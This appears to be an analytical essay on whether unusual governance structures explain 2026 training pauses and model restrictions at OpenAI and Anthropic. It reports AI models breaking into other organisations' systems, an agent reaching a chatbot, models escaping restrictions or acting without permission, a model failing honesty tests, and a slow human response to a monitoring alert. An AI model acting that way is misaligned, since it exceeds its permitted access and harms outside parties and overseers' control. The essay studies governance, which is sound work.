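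Some decisions have to be made too quickly for any board, so the person on duty must make them. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, if monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the September incident, the training run didn't stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A board can insist on clear rules and drills for such decisions, and it can ask afterwards why they failed.

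Directors also know only what the tests reveal. Anthropic checked its models before release but later wrote that these checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", so the break-ins would have surprised even a director who had read every report.

### What incidents, liability and pressure explain

Security incidents explain the timing of the training pauses better than governance does. OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face break-in and again after the agent reached the chatbot. Anthropic paused after its own models had broken into other organisations. In each case, the company had the same board and legal duties before the incident and hadn't paused.

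Fear of liability probably strengthened these decisions. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers can expect legal claims, and its legal position will be much worse if the agents do it again soon afterwards. An ordinary board that cared only about shareholders would have understood this. So the case for conventional governance would also predict the summer pauses, once directors knew about the break-ins.

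Government pressure is harder to assess because officials disagreed. Condon reported that lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". An AI company could have pleased him by continuing to train, but it might still have paused to discourage Congress or a state from passing stricter laws.

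Concern for reputation could explain nearly any safety decision, which makes that explanation hard to test. OpenAI's chief executive had endorsed Anthropic's call for an industry slowdown two weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and releasing a model that had failed its honesty tests would have looked bad. OpenAI was also looking for new investment, but that could have pushed it either way, because some investors might have wanted a sign of caution and others a new product.

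None of this accounts well for Anthropic's decisions in April. It limited Mythos Preview and redirected its engineers more than three months before it disclosed any break-in, and no regulator is known to have asked it to. Something internal, such as its leaders' beliefs, its staff, its structure or its fear of theft, made it act on a danger it had only measured. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms that February suggests that its leaders' beliefs were at least part of the reason.

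### Did the unusual structures make a difference?

Anthropic acted first, in April, and gave up the most obviously saleable product. OpenAI's first comparable restriction came in August. But Anthropic also seems to have been the first to have a model with cybersecurity skills strong enough to raise concern. When its own tests of Astra raised the same concern, OpenAI also delayed and restricted that model.

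Comparison with other companies favours the unusual structures only slightly. Anthropic, which announced its training pause at the end of August, was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal one, after OpenAI, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Models at Google DeepMind and Meta had also escaped restrictions or acted without permission, according to Exame, but neither company was known to have paused training. Of the five companies compared at the start, only the two with a trust or a nonprofit above the board had revealed pauses.

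A match like that could easily be luck. If two of the five companies had paused at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were OpenAI and Anthropic. Besides their structure, these two also differ from the others in that they had disclosed especially serious incidents and regularly publish long accounts of their safety work. Google or Meta might have paused some training in August without telling anyone.

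The eight decisions in the table are partly connected, so they count as fewer than eight pieces of evidence. Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, and three of OpenAI's four decisions came within about two months of the first. More than half of the eight came from one bad summer. The companies also chose which decisions to announce. If a risk officer at any of them asked for a delay in 2026 and was overruled, outsiders probably would not have heard about it, though such cases would reveal the most about a company's governance.

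None of the five leading AI companies has a board that ordinary investors could vote out, so there is no conventionally governed company to compare them with. If such a company had built a model like Mythos in April, its directors might have sold it to everyone, or they might have restricted it as Anthropic did because they feared legal liability if it shut down a hospital.
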